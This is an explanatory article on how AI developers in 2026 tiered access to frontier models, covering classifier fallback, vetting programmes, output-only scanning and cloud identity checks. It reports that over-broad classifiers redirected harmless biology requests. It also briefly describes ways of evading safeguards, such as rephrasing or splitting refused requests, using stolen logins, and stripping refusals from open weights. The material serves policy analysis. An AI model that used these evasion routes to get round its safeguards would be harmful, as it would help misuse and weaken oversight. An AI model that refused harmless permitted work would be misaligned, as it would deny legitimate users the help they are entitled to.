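# Access tiers for frontier AI models: limiting misuse and distributing power

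## What are access tiers, and why do they affect both misuse and power?

An access tier is a level of permission that determines which AI models, and which of their abilities, a class of users can use. In 2026, the developers of frontier models, the most generally capable AI systems of their time, made tiers a routine part of their product releases. Their main aim was to keep hacking and biology skills away from people who would use them to do harm.

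A release on 9 June 2026 is a simple example of access tiers. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released one underlying model under two names at the same price. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, a scheme for securing critical software. The two differ in their safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, separate AI systems that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as requests aimed at distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Instead of being refused, a flagged request goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. This is called fallback. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Glasswing partners.

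In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions Fable performed as well as Mythos. But Anthropic set Fable to fall back on most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, so biologists were affected far more than novelists. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent testing organisations could not fully evaluate the model, and that the fallback rate on one test, ProgramBench, was 100%. Permissions can also vary by field rather than rising through a single series of levels. Anthropic planned a separate programme that would give life scientists the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity ones still in place.

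Developers sort users because many of these skills are dual-use, meaning that they can serve both protective and harmful ends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced a vetting scheme, gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. Either a maintainer preparing a patch or a thief could make that request. Since the text often does not show which of them wrote it, developers look at who sent it. This approach borrows from the know-your-customer (KYC) rules of banking, which require a provider to verify who its customers are, and sometimes what they intend, before serving them. OpenAI may ask applicants to Daybreak, its programme for security workers, about their organisation, their skills in the field and the defensive work they plan to do. Schemes that give vetted users access that ordinary users do not have are called trusted-access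 programmes.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes the ideal technical solution as training a separate model for each class of user, so that no class can use a model with skills it should not have. This is too expensive at the frontier, because ten classes would need ten training runs. The paper's own method, GRAM, approximates the result in a single run, but its experiments used models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), far fewer than commercial frontier models have. Fable 5 therefore has every skill that Mythos 5 has, and the security of the public tier depends entirely on the classifiers around it.

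### How a model can reach its users

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from a system that only its developer can use to one with every component available to download. Four broad positions matter most for access tiers.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Some or all of the developer's staff | Almost everything, including whether outsiders know the model exists | GPT-6 Astra before September 2026 |
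| Restricted partners | Organisations that the developer has approved | Who enters, what they may do, and when access ends | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Public interface with safeguards | Anyone who can open an account | Filters, monitoring, usage limits and bans | Claude Fable 5 |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Licence terms, and little else | GPT-2 since November 2019 |

Even internal use needs rules once a model is dangerous enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. By then it had concluded that the model could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the precautions included stricter isolation, encryption of the saved model, and an evaluation that could block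 even internal use.

The weak point of limiting access to partners is that they may share it with others. Solaiman notes that a developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users share their screens or passwords, though the restriction still makes unauthorized access harder. With a public interface, the developer no longer chooses the users but keeps nearly every other control. Because the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can read the traffic, tighten a filter overnight or close an account. Anthropic went further with its Mythos-class models and required that all traffic, including business customers', be kept for 30 days to help it detect attacks that span many requests.

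Publishing the weights, the file of parameters that makes up the model, removes most of these controls. Users can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safety features, and the developer cannot recall the file. A planned, gradual release can also become an open one by accident. In 2022, Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman also sees value in openness, because outsiders can audit and study an open system far more easily. The testers who could not fully assess Fable 5 were limited by its closed access.

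### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI worried that its language model GPT-2 could help people produce disinformation, so in 2019 it tried an early form of staged release. It published the model in four sizes: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report, explains that the gaps allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. A privileged tier already existed, since in August OpenAI announced partnerships with four research organisations, including Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute, to analyse the full-size model before its public release. OpenAI also said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 independently.

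When OpenAI released the largest version, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The staged release may have prevented misuse, or there may have been little to prevent, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. A survey by the Cornell partners suggested that further delay would have made little difference, since people gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest model's.

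For the successor, GPT-3, OpenAI (2020) instead kept the weights and offered an application programming interface (API), which let other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. Companies had to apply for access, and before a product built on GPT-3 could go live, OpenAI reviewed how open-ended it was, how risky it was and who would use it. The first of the three reasons OpenAI gave for choosing an API over open weights was revenue, and another was that it could respond to misuse after the fact. In September OpenAI (2020) agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. By then, the API had drawn tens of thousands of applications. OpenAI (2021) removed the waitlist in November 2021, seventeen months after launch, crediting its progress on safeguards.

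Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, supplied the theory behind access tiers in *Structured Access* (2022). He defined structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, designed to prevent harmful use and to stop the user from getting around the restrictions by modifying or copying the system. Shevlane calls the measures against harmful use "use controls", and they can be procedural or built into the software. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis can vet users and refuse access to those who want it for that purpose, without having to remove medicine from the training data. Stopping users from getting around the restrictions requires controls on modification and reproduction, which in practice means keeping the model on the developer's own servers.

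By this standard, GPT-3 counts as structured access. GPT-2 does not, because a smaller version of it was worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and anyone who downloaded it could alter it. Shevlane argues that information about a dual-use technology has no "sweet spot", because people either know too little to use the technology at all or know enough to use it however they like. Developers can avoid this problem by letting people use the tool while withholding its design, which lets them allow some uses and block others.

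Today's tiers follow that design, with a few changes. In 2020, OpenAI's reviewers looked mainly at the product an applicant wanted to build, whereas its 2026 program for security work is based on identity and trust. Concern has shifted from spam and propaganda to working attacks on well-protected computer systems. Most users now get the newest model without a waitlist, but with some of its capabilities withheld. Governments, which had no visible role in the GPT-3 waitlist, now help decide who gets fuller access.

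### What an access rule settles

Solaiman puts the tension between concentrating power and limiting risk at the core of any release decision. With access tiers, the rule that determines how likely a harmful user is to get a capability also determines who gets it first, who gets it in full, and who decides on access. A developer who sets the rule only to limit misuse still settles these other questions by default.

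Access rules that prevent the same amount of misuse can differ in how fair they are. Suppose one rule admits fifty large companies picked by the developer, and another admits anyone who passes a published test of identity and purpose. The two might keep out equally many criminals, but they would give the head start to very different people, and a small firm would know how to qualify only under the second.

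Lead time is the period between a restricted group getting a capability and everyone else getting an equivalent. It can be short. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that some Daybreak organisations would get Astra first and paying customers would get it "in the coming days". Anthropic's partners had the first Mythos model nine weeks before Fable 5 brought that class of model to the public. For the hacking skills, lead time had not ended by November, when Anthropic still offered Mythos only to organisations that applied for it (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A gatekeeper, the company or public body that decides who enters a tier, does not fully control when lead time ends, because another developer can match the capability and release it to everyone, as the groups that replicated GPT-2 could have done.

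Users can get early access to a capability without getting full access to it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported the results of OpenAI's tests of requests for advanced cybersecurity work. The specialist model GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests, the version for approved defenders in the lower Daybreak tier to 2%, and the standard model to 1.5%. Access for the most sensitive work therefore depended almost entirely on a defender's tier within the programme, rather than on admission to it.

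These choices affect three kinds of power, the most immediate of which is developers' power over their customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described organisations that had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to its first Mythos model. A developer in that position can admit, refuse or remove customers, and it controls the supply of the product it sells.

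Shevlane anticipated the complaint and gave two answers. The first is that governments or independent bodies can set the rules that developers apply. The second is that open release would not distribute power in the way its supporters expect. It lets each person use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it, and the already powerful may gain most, just as the police gain most from handcuffs that anyone can buy. This analogy fits hacking poorly, because a software exploit works for whoever holds it, with or without legal authority. The first answer is stronger, but it concedes that power stays with the developer until some outside body has a share in the decision.

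Admitted firms also gain power over excluded rivals. Axios observed that advantage in cybersecurity came largely from talent, data and infrastructure for decades, and now also comes from access to models. A security company with Mythos can offer clients searches that Fable's classifiers would block for a competitor. Microsoft's GPT-3 licence gave it a similar advantage in 2020, although no safety argument was needed to justify that deal.

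Access tiers also give states power over companies and other states. Anthropic expands access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the US government, and for part of June 2026 a government order closed both of its new models to all foreign nationals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators run the tiers instead of developers, and that the tiers be based on the user's purpose, such as learning, exploration or frontier work. This would answer the complaint that private companies decide who gains power, but it would also let an authority with foreign rivals and domestic critics decide who gets access.

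### Timeline of 2026

- 5 February: OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot that ties stronger hacking skills to verified identity.
- 7 April: Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from the public and opens it to Project Glasswing partners.
- April: OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber for defensive work and, as Neowin reported, broadens access to thousands of developers.
- May: OpenAI launches Daybreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*.
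- May: OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber in a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure.
- 2 June: Anthropic widens access to Mythos Preview, which now reaches more than 200 companies and governments.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners.
- 12 June: The US government bars non-US nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all customers.
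- 26 June: Anthropic begins to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations.
- 30 June: The US Department of Commerce lifts its restrictions on both models.
- August: OpenAI adds two tiers to its programme, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.
- 1 September: Anthropic (2026) releases Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users.
- 3 September: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.
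- 5 November: OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a specialist model, at first for a small number of approved customers, as Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*.
- 9 November: Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with Mythos open to applicants in cybersecurity and biomedical research.

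## How do AI companies decide who gets which capabilities?

At the start of 2026, OpenAI let individual security workers verify themselves online for privileged access, while Anthropic picked about 50 organisations that looked after important software. By December both companies ran application programmes with several tiers, identity checks and security requirements. Independent researchers could now apply for lighter safeguards on Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, but not on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a reversal of the companies' earlier positions on individual access.

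### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that came with automated monitors for suspicious cyber activity. The company expected the monitors to disrupt legitimate security work as well, so individuals who proved their identity would get fewer refusals. Teams that needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only scheme. OpenAI wanted to move early because it expected other developers to offer similar models soon, some with open weights. It also committed $10 million in credits for defensive work.

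Users verified their identity by submitting a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processed, according to Willison (2026). Larger teams instead applied through an OpenAI account representative, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026).

In April OpenAI added more tiers and reserved a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest. This version of GPT-5.4 had extra training to make it less likely to refuse legitimate security work. It could also examine compiled software for flaws or hidden malware without the source code. OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) and planned to automate its checks over time, so that it would not decide case by case who deserved protection. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should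 be in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

OpenAI first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to security vendors, organisations and researchers it had vetted, and did not yet offer the model to US government agencies. The top tier needed a fuller review than the automated check because a passport shows who someone is, but not whether they work in cyber defence.

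By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. When a user asks for a working exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. When the user then asks it to run the exploit against a live website, GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines and suggests checks on systems the user owns. Given the same request, the specialist GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and tests it on a local server.

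The levels differed mostly in what they permitted. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to make it much more skilled. Even for users with trusted access, safeguards still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third parties' systems. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on stronger account security, because a criminal with a stolen login could otherwise bypass the vetting.

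That summer OpenAI made the scheme part of Daybreak, its suite of security products. In June, OpenAI's help page still described the three levels by model name. The two tiers that followed in August, Blue and Red, apply to many models, so OpenAI can add a new model to a tier without designing another scheme for it.

### What each Daybreak tier allows

In late November OpenAI set out the following arrangement.

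| Level | Who may apply | What OpenAI checks | Models that refuse less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | No Daybreak review | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, companies and governments | Identity, the applicant's security skills, the planned defensive work, the risks, and how far the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, and earlier general models such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
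| Daybreak Red | Businesses and other enterprise organisations | The same factors, for advanced security testing and vulnerability research | All the Blue models, plus GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations already in Red | A separate approval, and a check that the required security setup is in place | Everything in Red, plus GPT-6 Cyber |

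A user's tier determines both what they can ask of a model and how recent a model they can use with fewer refusals. Someone with Blue access gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but faces the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Sol. If an organisation has Red approval, its Blue users also get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra and the two GPT-6.1 models. Independent researchers can't get this extra access through an employer, and they can't apply for Red themselves, although OpenAI notes that some individuals may have it as an exception.

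After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular users, groups or software projects. The user must then switch it on for the request, either with a toggle in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, or with a setting in the API call. The toggle is off by default. Employees who leave it off, or whom the administrator has not enabled, get the same refusals as any other customer.

API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from an internet address on an approved list, so a stolen access key is of little use from a criminal's own computer. OpenAI bars Daybreak customers from reselling access, building it into a product for outsiders, or relaying requests for others. Companies that want to serve their own customers must go through a separate partner programme.

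Customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. This rule is harder to enforce than the address list, because a model usually cannot verify that a website's owner has agreed to an attack on it. In May, OpenAI wrote that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users were targeting and whether they had authorization.

OpenAI tells customers that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees approval. It offers Red only to organisations, so a researcher who works alone cannot apply, even if they meet every test of character and competence.

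### Project Glasswing and the public Claude models

Anthropic's first access scheme, Project Glasswing, had no tiers. It launched in April, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of partners that included Amazon Web Services, CyberScoop reported. Anthropic says there were roughly 50 partners, though Axios counted about 40 at the time. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many from industries largely missing from the first group, including power, water, healthcare and communications.

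*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why Anthropic chose the partners it did. Each partner maintained code where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. This test gives more weight to how many people an attack could affect than to how much an organisation needs help. A regional hospital would be unlikely to qualify even if its defences were poor, but its software supplier might.

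Anthropic did not think Glasswing could protect everyone. It expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing's 200 partners were at most a thousandth of that total. To reach the rest, Anthropic wanted to put a Mythos-class model on general sale with safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. On 2 June it wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built such safeguards. A week later it released Fable 5 with new safeguards that it judged robust enough.

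Fallback made that release easier to accept, because users still got an answer from a capable model in the fewer than 5% of sessions that triggered a classifier. Anthropic admitted that, in order to release the model sooner, it had made the classifiers broader than it would have liked.

Anthropic has since narrowed these safeguards. *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, reports that the cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session for users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. As part of the change, Anthropic let Fable look for vulnerabilities in source code. Requests to write exploits, carry out penetration tests (authorized attacks that probe a system's defences) or scan compiled programs for flaws still went to a weaker Opus model. In biology, the safeguards intervened 85% less often on harmless medical questions and elementary biology than they had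 at launch, but continued to redirect professional research.

Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, the gap between their scores roughly measures what the public tier loses. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a test of scientific work done by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Programmers and many scientists therefore lose little by using Fable. The loss falls mainly on people who work entirely in a restricted area, and Anthropic built its verification programmes for them.

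### The Cyber Verification Program

Before October, the Cyber Verification Program had one level of access, which covered only Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, and each includes Mythos 5.2. The table is based on Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood in early December.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
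|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, and confirming reported vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on systems, and developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

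The lowest tier is open to a bug hunter with an ordinary paid subscription. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that they use multi-factor login and replace their API keys at least every seven days. Access to Glasswing was much more restricted, since Anthropic chose the members and most had to be important to 100 million people.

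Applicants for Red Team Access must prove their competence, and the evidence required depends on the type of applicant. A company with in-house testers must show that it has a proper security programme, such as by holding a recognised security certificate or having run a paid bug bounty scheme for at least a year. It must also show that its testers are qualified, through certifications, public research or a redacted report of their work. A testing firm can instead show an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Smaller firms without any of these can qualify with a year-old business registration, public information about their services, two certified testers and a redacted document from a recent job.

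With that last option, small firms have a published list of what they need, which they lacked when Anthropic chose partners itself. However, Anthropic warns that matching a description does not ensure approval. Both upper tiers also require background checks and organisation-controlled devices, which cost money.

Anthropic and the US government together review every new application for Specialized Access, the top tier. Applicants must show that they have authority to test systemically important infrastructure and explain what Red Team Access prevents them from doing. Running a power grid or a bank is not enough by itself. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explained that when the tiers began, Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into this tier without a fresh review for current models. Many of them had been admitted to Glasswing because they maintained critical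 code, which is close to the qualification that Anthropic now considers insufficient for new applicants. The organisations that Anthropic happened to choose in the spring have therefore gained a lasting advantage.

The October guide also listed reasons for refusing an organisation, some of which have little to do with its conduct. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access, so an honest and competent security firm could be refused because of the country it works in. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

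Even customers in the highest tier may not use Claude for extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data. The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a vetted penetration tester who asks about virology faces the same restrictions as before.

### Output-only access

Most organisations will never employ a penetration tester, and many that need protection could not use Mythos well if they had it. Since August, Anthropic has offered these organisations output-only access, in which a customer receives a fixed kind of result from a restricted model but cannot prompt it.

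Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, is the clearest example. A customer on an Enterprise plan selects a repository of its own code, and Mythos searches it for vulnerabilities. For each one, the customer sees the type of flaw, ratings of its severity and of the model's confidence, and a suggested fix. A person must approve every patch. To work on a fix interactively, the customer uses whichever Claude models it could already use, so the scan doesn't give it direct access to Mythos. Anthropic is also helping security companies build Mythos into their own products on the same principle.

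In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic defends this arrangement by arguing that the greatest risk arises when a malicious user can steer a model directly. A user who can write prompts can rephrase a refused request, split it into innocent-looking pieces, or ask for an exploit once the model finds a flaw, while a user who can only press "scan" can do none of these. Anthropic and its partners also monitor whether the model stays within its intended task.

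Output-only access removes the most dangerous step, writing the exploit, but it still lets customers search for vulnerabilities, and a list of those is itself useful to an attacker. A thief who scanned stolen code could find its weaknesses, then write the exploit by hand or with another model. The safety of output-only access therefore depends on customers scanning only code that belongs to them. This kind of access also changes who holds power, because a hospital that buys a scanner gets much of the protection, but the scanner's vendor has the relationship with Anthropic.

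A firm in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program may at first use the model only for its own security, and it needs Anthropic's approval for each service or product it wants to sell. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Since October, it has also accepted applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

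Defenders who qualify for access may still be unable to afford it. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software and may have no budget for large scans, so in August Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund of Claude credits for organisations that help secure that software.

### Access for biologists

In biology, both companies have moved more slowly and admitted fewer people. In August, Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted places for scientists, but biologists and chemists could use theirs only with Opus-class models because of Fable's restrictions. By then, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a programme it had promised in June, which would lift those restrictions for life scientists. It developed the programme with the US government and now calls it the Life Sciences Verification Program.

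In September, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to a set of US organisations. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it said it had recently expanded the programme, and it invited organisations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply. Anthropic lists the certificates a penetration tester needs, but its announcements describe eligible biologists only in general terms.

OpenAI built a specialist model, GPT-Rosalind, to help life scientists with tasks such as reviewing evidence, forming hypotheses and planning experiments. It launched in April, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI limited it at first to qualified enterprise customers in the United States. The first customers included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute, and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).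 OpenAI reserved access for organisations that do legitimate research, work to improve human health and maintain strong security and governance.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a second route for institutions that need fewer restrictions on the company's other services. It is open only to selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, and the company reviews their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. Having a contract with OpenAI does not guarantee entry to Daybreak. The terms of OpenAI's biology programme limit each customer to the activities in its approved application, which may range from vaccine development to supervised teaching.

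AI companies have reason to be cautious with biological capabilities, because a mistake with a pathogen could be far harder to repair than a mistake with software. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train models. But access went first mostly to established institutions. A large drug company has biosafety officers, lawyers and an existing account, which a small laboratory with an equally good project may lack.

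### Google's staggered releases

Google has relied more on timing. In July it introduced a model for finding and patching vulnerabilities, which *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) presented as a tool for defenders. In September it introduced the Fairwind Program, which *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) described as limited access to Google's cyber defence tools for governments and trusted partners.

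Google has since released new frontier models through Fairwind first. A select group of defenders got Gemini 4 Argon on 1 October, apparently without the usual guardrails, judging by the headline *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). The next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, also went to vetted defenders first, as *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 29 October. By 10 November, Google had opened it to paying developers and businesses, according to *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026).

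The reported lead time for Carbon was thus about twelve days, which is enough to scan some important code but probably too short to fix everything a scan turns up. Google also has a variant with stronger security skills, Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber. Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* reported that Japanese government agencies, financial institutions and infrastructure operators would get it early. In that case, Google and its partners decided access for a whole country's key institutions at once.

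### Criteria, openness and appeals

Some of the companies' criteria reduce the chance of misuse, such as checks on an applicant's ID or login system. Others favour applicants who would make the best use of a scarce tool. OpenAI considers how far an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and Glasswing preferred partners whose failure would affect 100 million people. An applicant who poses no danger could still score badly on both of these. Such criteria make sense while places are few, but they become harder to justify on safety grounds as a programme grows.

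OpenAI promised objective criteria in April, but Anthropic now comes closer to providing them. OpenAI tells Daybreak applicants which factors it weighs but not how much evidence is enough, whereas Anthropic gives Red Team applicants a list of acceptable documents. OpenAI explains more precisely what approved applicants get, with a table showing how each tier affects each model.

Neither company says much publicly about who it has admitted. OpenAI named the first organisations in its programme in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), two days after announcing GPT-5.4-Cyber. Anthropic named members of Glasswing's first group but described the 150 that joined in June only by sector and number of countries. The companies' guides for applicants don't give the number of applicants or the share accepted, so outsiders cannot check whether small or foreign firms fare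 worse.

The rules can also change quickly. In early October, Anthropic aimed to answer every application to the Cyber Verification Program within seven business days. By December, it had a separate target for each tier except the most demanding, which had none. These changes may well be sensible, but a company can make them by editing a web page, without the notice or consultation that a public licensing body would normally owe applicants.

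A rejected applicant has few options. Anthropic lets it reapply after seven days and recommends including stronger evidence. Organisations that apply for too high a tier can receive a lower one while the review continues. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI tells approved users whose defensive requests are still blocked to contact its support staff. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's *Request access* says that rejected institutions may be eligible later. Only the company that made a decision can reconsider it, so none of these options amounts to an appeal.

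### What users give up in privacy

Customers usually have to accept more surveillance to enter a higher tier. Anthropic's 30-day data storage rule for Mythos-class models also covers Fable, including when a customer uses it through another company's cloud. Anthropic promised not to train new models on the stored data and to use it only for safety. It logs each time an employee looks at the data, and deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases.

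Anthropic keeps the data to catch attacks that span many requests. OpenAI similarly warned in April that its most permissive models might not be available to customers with zero data retention, which means the developer stores none of their traffic. It was especially concerned about people using the models through other platforms, where it could see less about who they were and what they wanted. Daybreak approval still does not include zero retention by default, and GPT-6 Cyber customers with zero retention must also set up a system called Private Safety Processing.

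The storage rule poses a considerable risk to security teams, whose prompts may describe unfixed flaws in their own networks. A month's worth of those prompts would be valuable to a thief or a foreign intelligence service. Businesses complained about the rule, and Anthropic responded by developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers. The data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls, where automated systems check it for misuse. By default, the customer's own staff carry out any human review.

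Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn, but it was not generally available in early December. In the meantime, organisations exempt from the storage rule can use the Cyber Verification Program for internal work without Anthropic retaining their data. The exemption is only for organisations, so an independent researcher who joins the programme must let Anthropic store their work as well as provide a photo ID.

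## What would identity checks on cloud computing add?

AI companies can vet the users of their own models, but they have no control over someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented chips. With an account at a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power, that person can remove the model's refusals, train it further on their own data, or train a new model from scratch. The cloud provider is then the only company that deals with the user, so some researchers and officials want it to run know-your-customer checks.

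### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed identity checks for customers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is rented processing, storage or networking on which customers can run software they choose. The concern predated the AI boom. According to JD Supra's *Deadline to Comment on Proposed Rules*, officials believed foreign hackers were using American servers for espionage, theft of trade secrets and attacks on critical infrastructure. They feared the same people would rent larger clusters to train models that could automate the attacks.

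The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that also runs export controls, made the proposal in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It rested on two presidential orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 required Commerce to make American IaaS providers verify their foreign customers. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added reports on the training of large models. Both relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The proposal therefore covered only foreign customers, although providers would have had to collect enough information from every customer to tell who was foreign.

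Each provider would have needed a written customer identification programme, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) compared to those banks have run for many years. The provider would have recorded a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and then verified the customer's identity. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify its beneficial owners. Greenberg Traurig's *Cloud Services Compliance* defines a beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. If five partners each owned 20%, none would have met the ownership threshold, so the provider would have had to work out which of them exercised substantial control.

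American providers had to make sure that their foreign resellers, firms abroad that rent capacity from them and sell it on, ran identification programmes too. Otherwise, a customer whom Amazon had turned away could have rented Amazon's servers through a small firm overseas. Miller & Chevalier (2024) noted that small resellers could adopt their provider's programme instead of writing their own, and that providers would have up to a year to comply.

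Providers also had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Commerce put off defining such a model in technical terms, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model. In the meantime, Biden's order had set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations on a very large cluster. Providers do not normally know what their customers are computing, so Commerce asked the public to suggest "red flags" that would create a presumption of large-scale training, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*.

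Commerce could also order providers to refuse particular customers or whole countries, or to impose conditions on them. It could exempt a provider from the identification programme if the provider's security measures against abuse were good enough, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI*.

### Egan and Heim's narrower scheme

A few months earlier, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, had argued for a check on far fewer people. Janet Egan was then at the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They wanted the US government to work with industry on four tasks:

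1. Set a threshold of computing power that captures the development of high-risk frontier models while sparing other developers, and move it as the technology changes.
2. Tell providers clearly which records to keep and which high-risk customers to report.
3. Build enough expertise inside government to design, run and enforce the scheme.
4. Persuade other countries to adopt compatible rules.

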